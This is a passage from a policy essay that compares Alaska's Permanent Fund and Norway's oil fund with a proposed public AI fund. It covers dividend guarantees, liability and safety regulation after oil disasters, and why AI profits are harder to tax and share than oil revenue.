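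A constitutional guarantee would change that, but others would bear the shortfall. Keithley favours reserving half of each year's withdrawal for dividends. This year that would give 600,000 people about $3,300 each and leave the state $2 billion instead of the $3.3 billion it kept, so it would have to cut services or raise taxes by $1.3 billion. The guarantee would still be affordable in the long run because the dividend would fall whenever the fund did. Promising a fixed sum, such as $1,000 a year for ever, would be much riskier.

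Protecting the shares in a public AI fund therefore isn't enough to protect the payments. Sanders's bill leaves payments to a yearly vote in Congress, so they would be as exposed as Alaska's dividend. The fund itself would be less secure than Alaska's principal, because Congress could repeal the law that created it.

Norway has kept its guideline without constitutional protection, which complicates the case for such protection. Its main parties agreed on the guideline while the fund was small, the government publishes what it withdraws, and each party can accuse the others of exceeding the limit. No law can create that agreement, and in the United States the two parties disagree sharply on whether the public should own companies at all.

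### Whether sharing oil money made the industry safer

Like other fixed shares of a company's earnings, a royalty or a profit tax gives an oil company no new reason to prevent spills. Alaska's history is consistent with this. In March 1989, seven years after the first dividend, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil into Prince William Sound. Alaskans' claim on oil income gave them no power over how Exxon crewed its ships.

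Liability and safety rules had clearer effects. Exxon spent more than $2 billion on the clean-up and about $1 billion more to settle claims by the state and federal governments, which gave other shippers a reason to be careful. Congress then passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which raised liability limits and gradually required tankers to have double hulls. *The effectiveness of double hulls in reducing vessel-accident oil spillage* (Yip, Talley and Jin, 2011) estimates that a double hull reduces the average spill by 62% in tanker accidents and by 20% in barge accidents.

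Liability works less well when a company can escape it by going bankrupt. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), Judson Boomhower studied a Texas rule that made oil and gas producers post bonds against environmental damage. About 5% of producers left the business immediately, mostly small ones with poor environmental records. Among the smaller producers that stayed, output fell somewhat and environmental outcomes improved sharply. The bonds worked because producers expected to lose money if they were careless. An AI developer that could cause more harm than it could pay for is in a similar position to a producer without a bond, and a general share of its profits would not correct this.

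Taking a share of the revenue can also make the government a worse regulator. Until 2010, the US Minerals Management Service both collected the government's income from offshore drilling and oversaw drilling safety. In April of that year, an explosion on the *Deepwater Horizon* rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 people and caused the largest marine oil spill in the country's history. The government broke the agency up, and the presidential commission that investigated the disaster concluded that the pursuit of revenue had come to dominate the agency's work at the expense of safety. Norway had separated its offshore safety regulator from the directorate that manages its oil resources in 2004. Its main safety reforms came after the *Alexander L. Kielland* platform capsized in 1980, killing 123 people. That was 16 years before the oil fund received its first deposit.

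It is harder to establish whether dividends make citizens favour more drilling. Most Alaskans have long supported drilling in the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge, and in 2020 about 58% of them voted against a higher tax on the largest oil fields. But oil also provides jobs and pays for much of the state budget, and either could explain those votes without the dividend.

The dividend gives Alaskans little reason to want another oil field. Suppose a new field brings the state $1 billion in royalties. If a quarter goes into the fund, the yearly withdrawal rises by 5% of $250 million, or $12.5 million. Even if half of that went to dividends, 600,000 people would each get only about $10 more a year. The other $750 million, or $1,250 per person, would go straight into the budget. If oil revenue makes Alaskans lenient towards oil companies, it probably does so through the budget.

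A diversified AI fund would weaken the public's financial interest in any single developer in the same way. Citizens would have much more to lose from strict regulation if their payments came directly from AI companies' dividends, or if taxes on AI paid for their schools and hospitals.

### How AI profits differ from oil

Oil in the ground usually belongs to the state before anyone drills for it. Alaska already owned the land at Prudhoe Bay when companies found oil there in 1968, and Norway declared in 1963 that the resources under its seabed belonged to the state. Both could set terms before the companies invested, and a company that disliked the terms could not take the oil elsewhere. AI developers already own their models, so a government that wants a share has to tax the developers, buy the share or persuade them to give it.

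Governments do own some things that AI developers need, such as land for data centres and access to the electricity grid. They could ask for shares in return before the companies build. But a data centre can go in many places, so a state that asked for 5% of the company would probably lose the project to one that asked for nothing. Only a large market acting as a whole, such as the United States or the European Union, could bargain the way a state with oil can.

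AI profits are also easier to move. Norway can take 78% of oil profits because the oil stays where it is and because the state shares the costs. Companies can deduct what they invest, and the state refunds part of their losses, so it bears about the same fraction of the cost of a failed well as it takes of the profit from a successful one. Under a similar tax on AI, the government would have to pay developers while they lost money. A 78% refund on the $14 billion that OpenAI expected to lose in 2026 would be about $11 billion. A tax that high would discourage risky investment without such refunds, but paying them would mean that taxpayers funded AI companies for years in the hope of later profits.

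The amount of money is far less certain, too. Geologists can estimate how much oil a field holds, although nobody knows what price it will fetch. AI developers may earn enormous profits, or competition may force them to pass nearly all the gains to their customers. Mongolia spent its coal money before earning it, and a government that promised citizens an AI dividend now would be taking the same risk. Promising a percentage of whatever the fund earns would be safer.

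An oil fund also invests its oil money in other assets. Norway's fund owns shares in more than 7,000 companies, according to Vigsnæs, so a slump in oil prices no longer threatens most of its wealth. A fund that had to keep its AI shares would remain dependent on one industry. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, adds that a government that sold shares to make up for AI companies' small dividends would lose influence with every sale. A fund that owned half of a company and sold 5% of its holding each year would own 30% after ten years and 18% after twenty. Cameron concludes that the government cannot sustainably both regulate through its shares and spend the gains from them. That is too strong for a fund that pays out slowly. If it sold 1% of its holding a year, it would still own 45% after ten years, though it could offer people only small payments.

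Finally, oil revenue has an obvious group of owners, the people who live where the oil lies, although the Supreme Court had to decide whether newcomers to Alaska counted equally. AI has no such obvious group. Its users and the people who wrote its training data live all over the world, and an American fund modeled on Alaska's would leave most of them out.

Norway's fund has large holdings in Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet, so Norwegians gain when AI does well, without a promise from any company. Other countries can buy shares too, but like Norway they would pay the market price, which already includes the profits that investors expect. A country that buys now will earn an ordinary return if those expectations prove right, and more only if AI turns out to be more profitable than investors expect. The public needs a gift or a tax to receive a share of the rents that investors already foresee.
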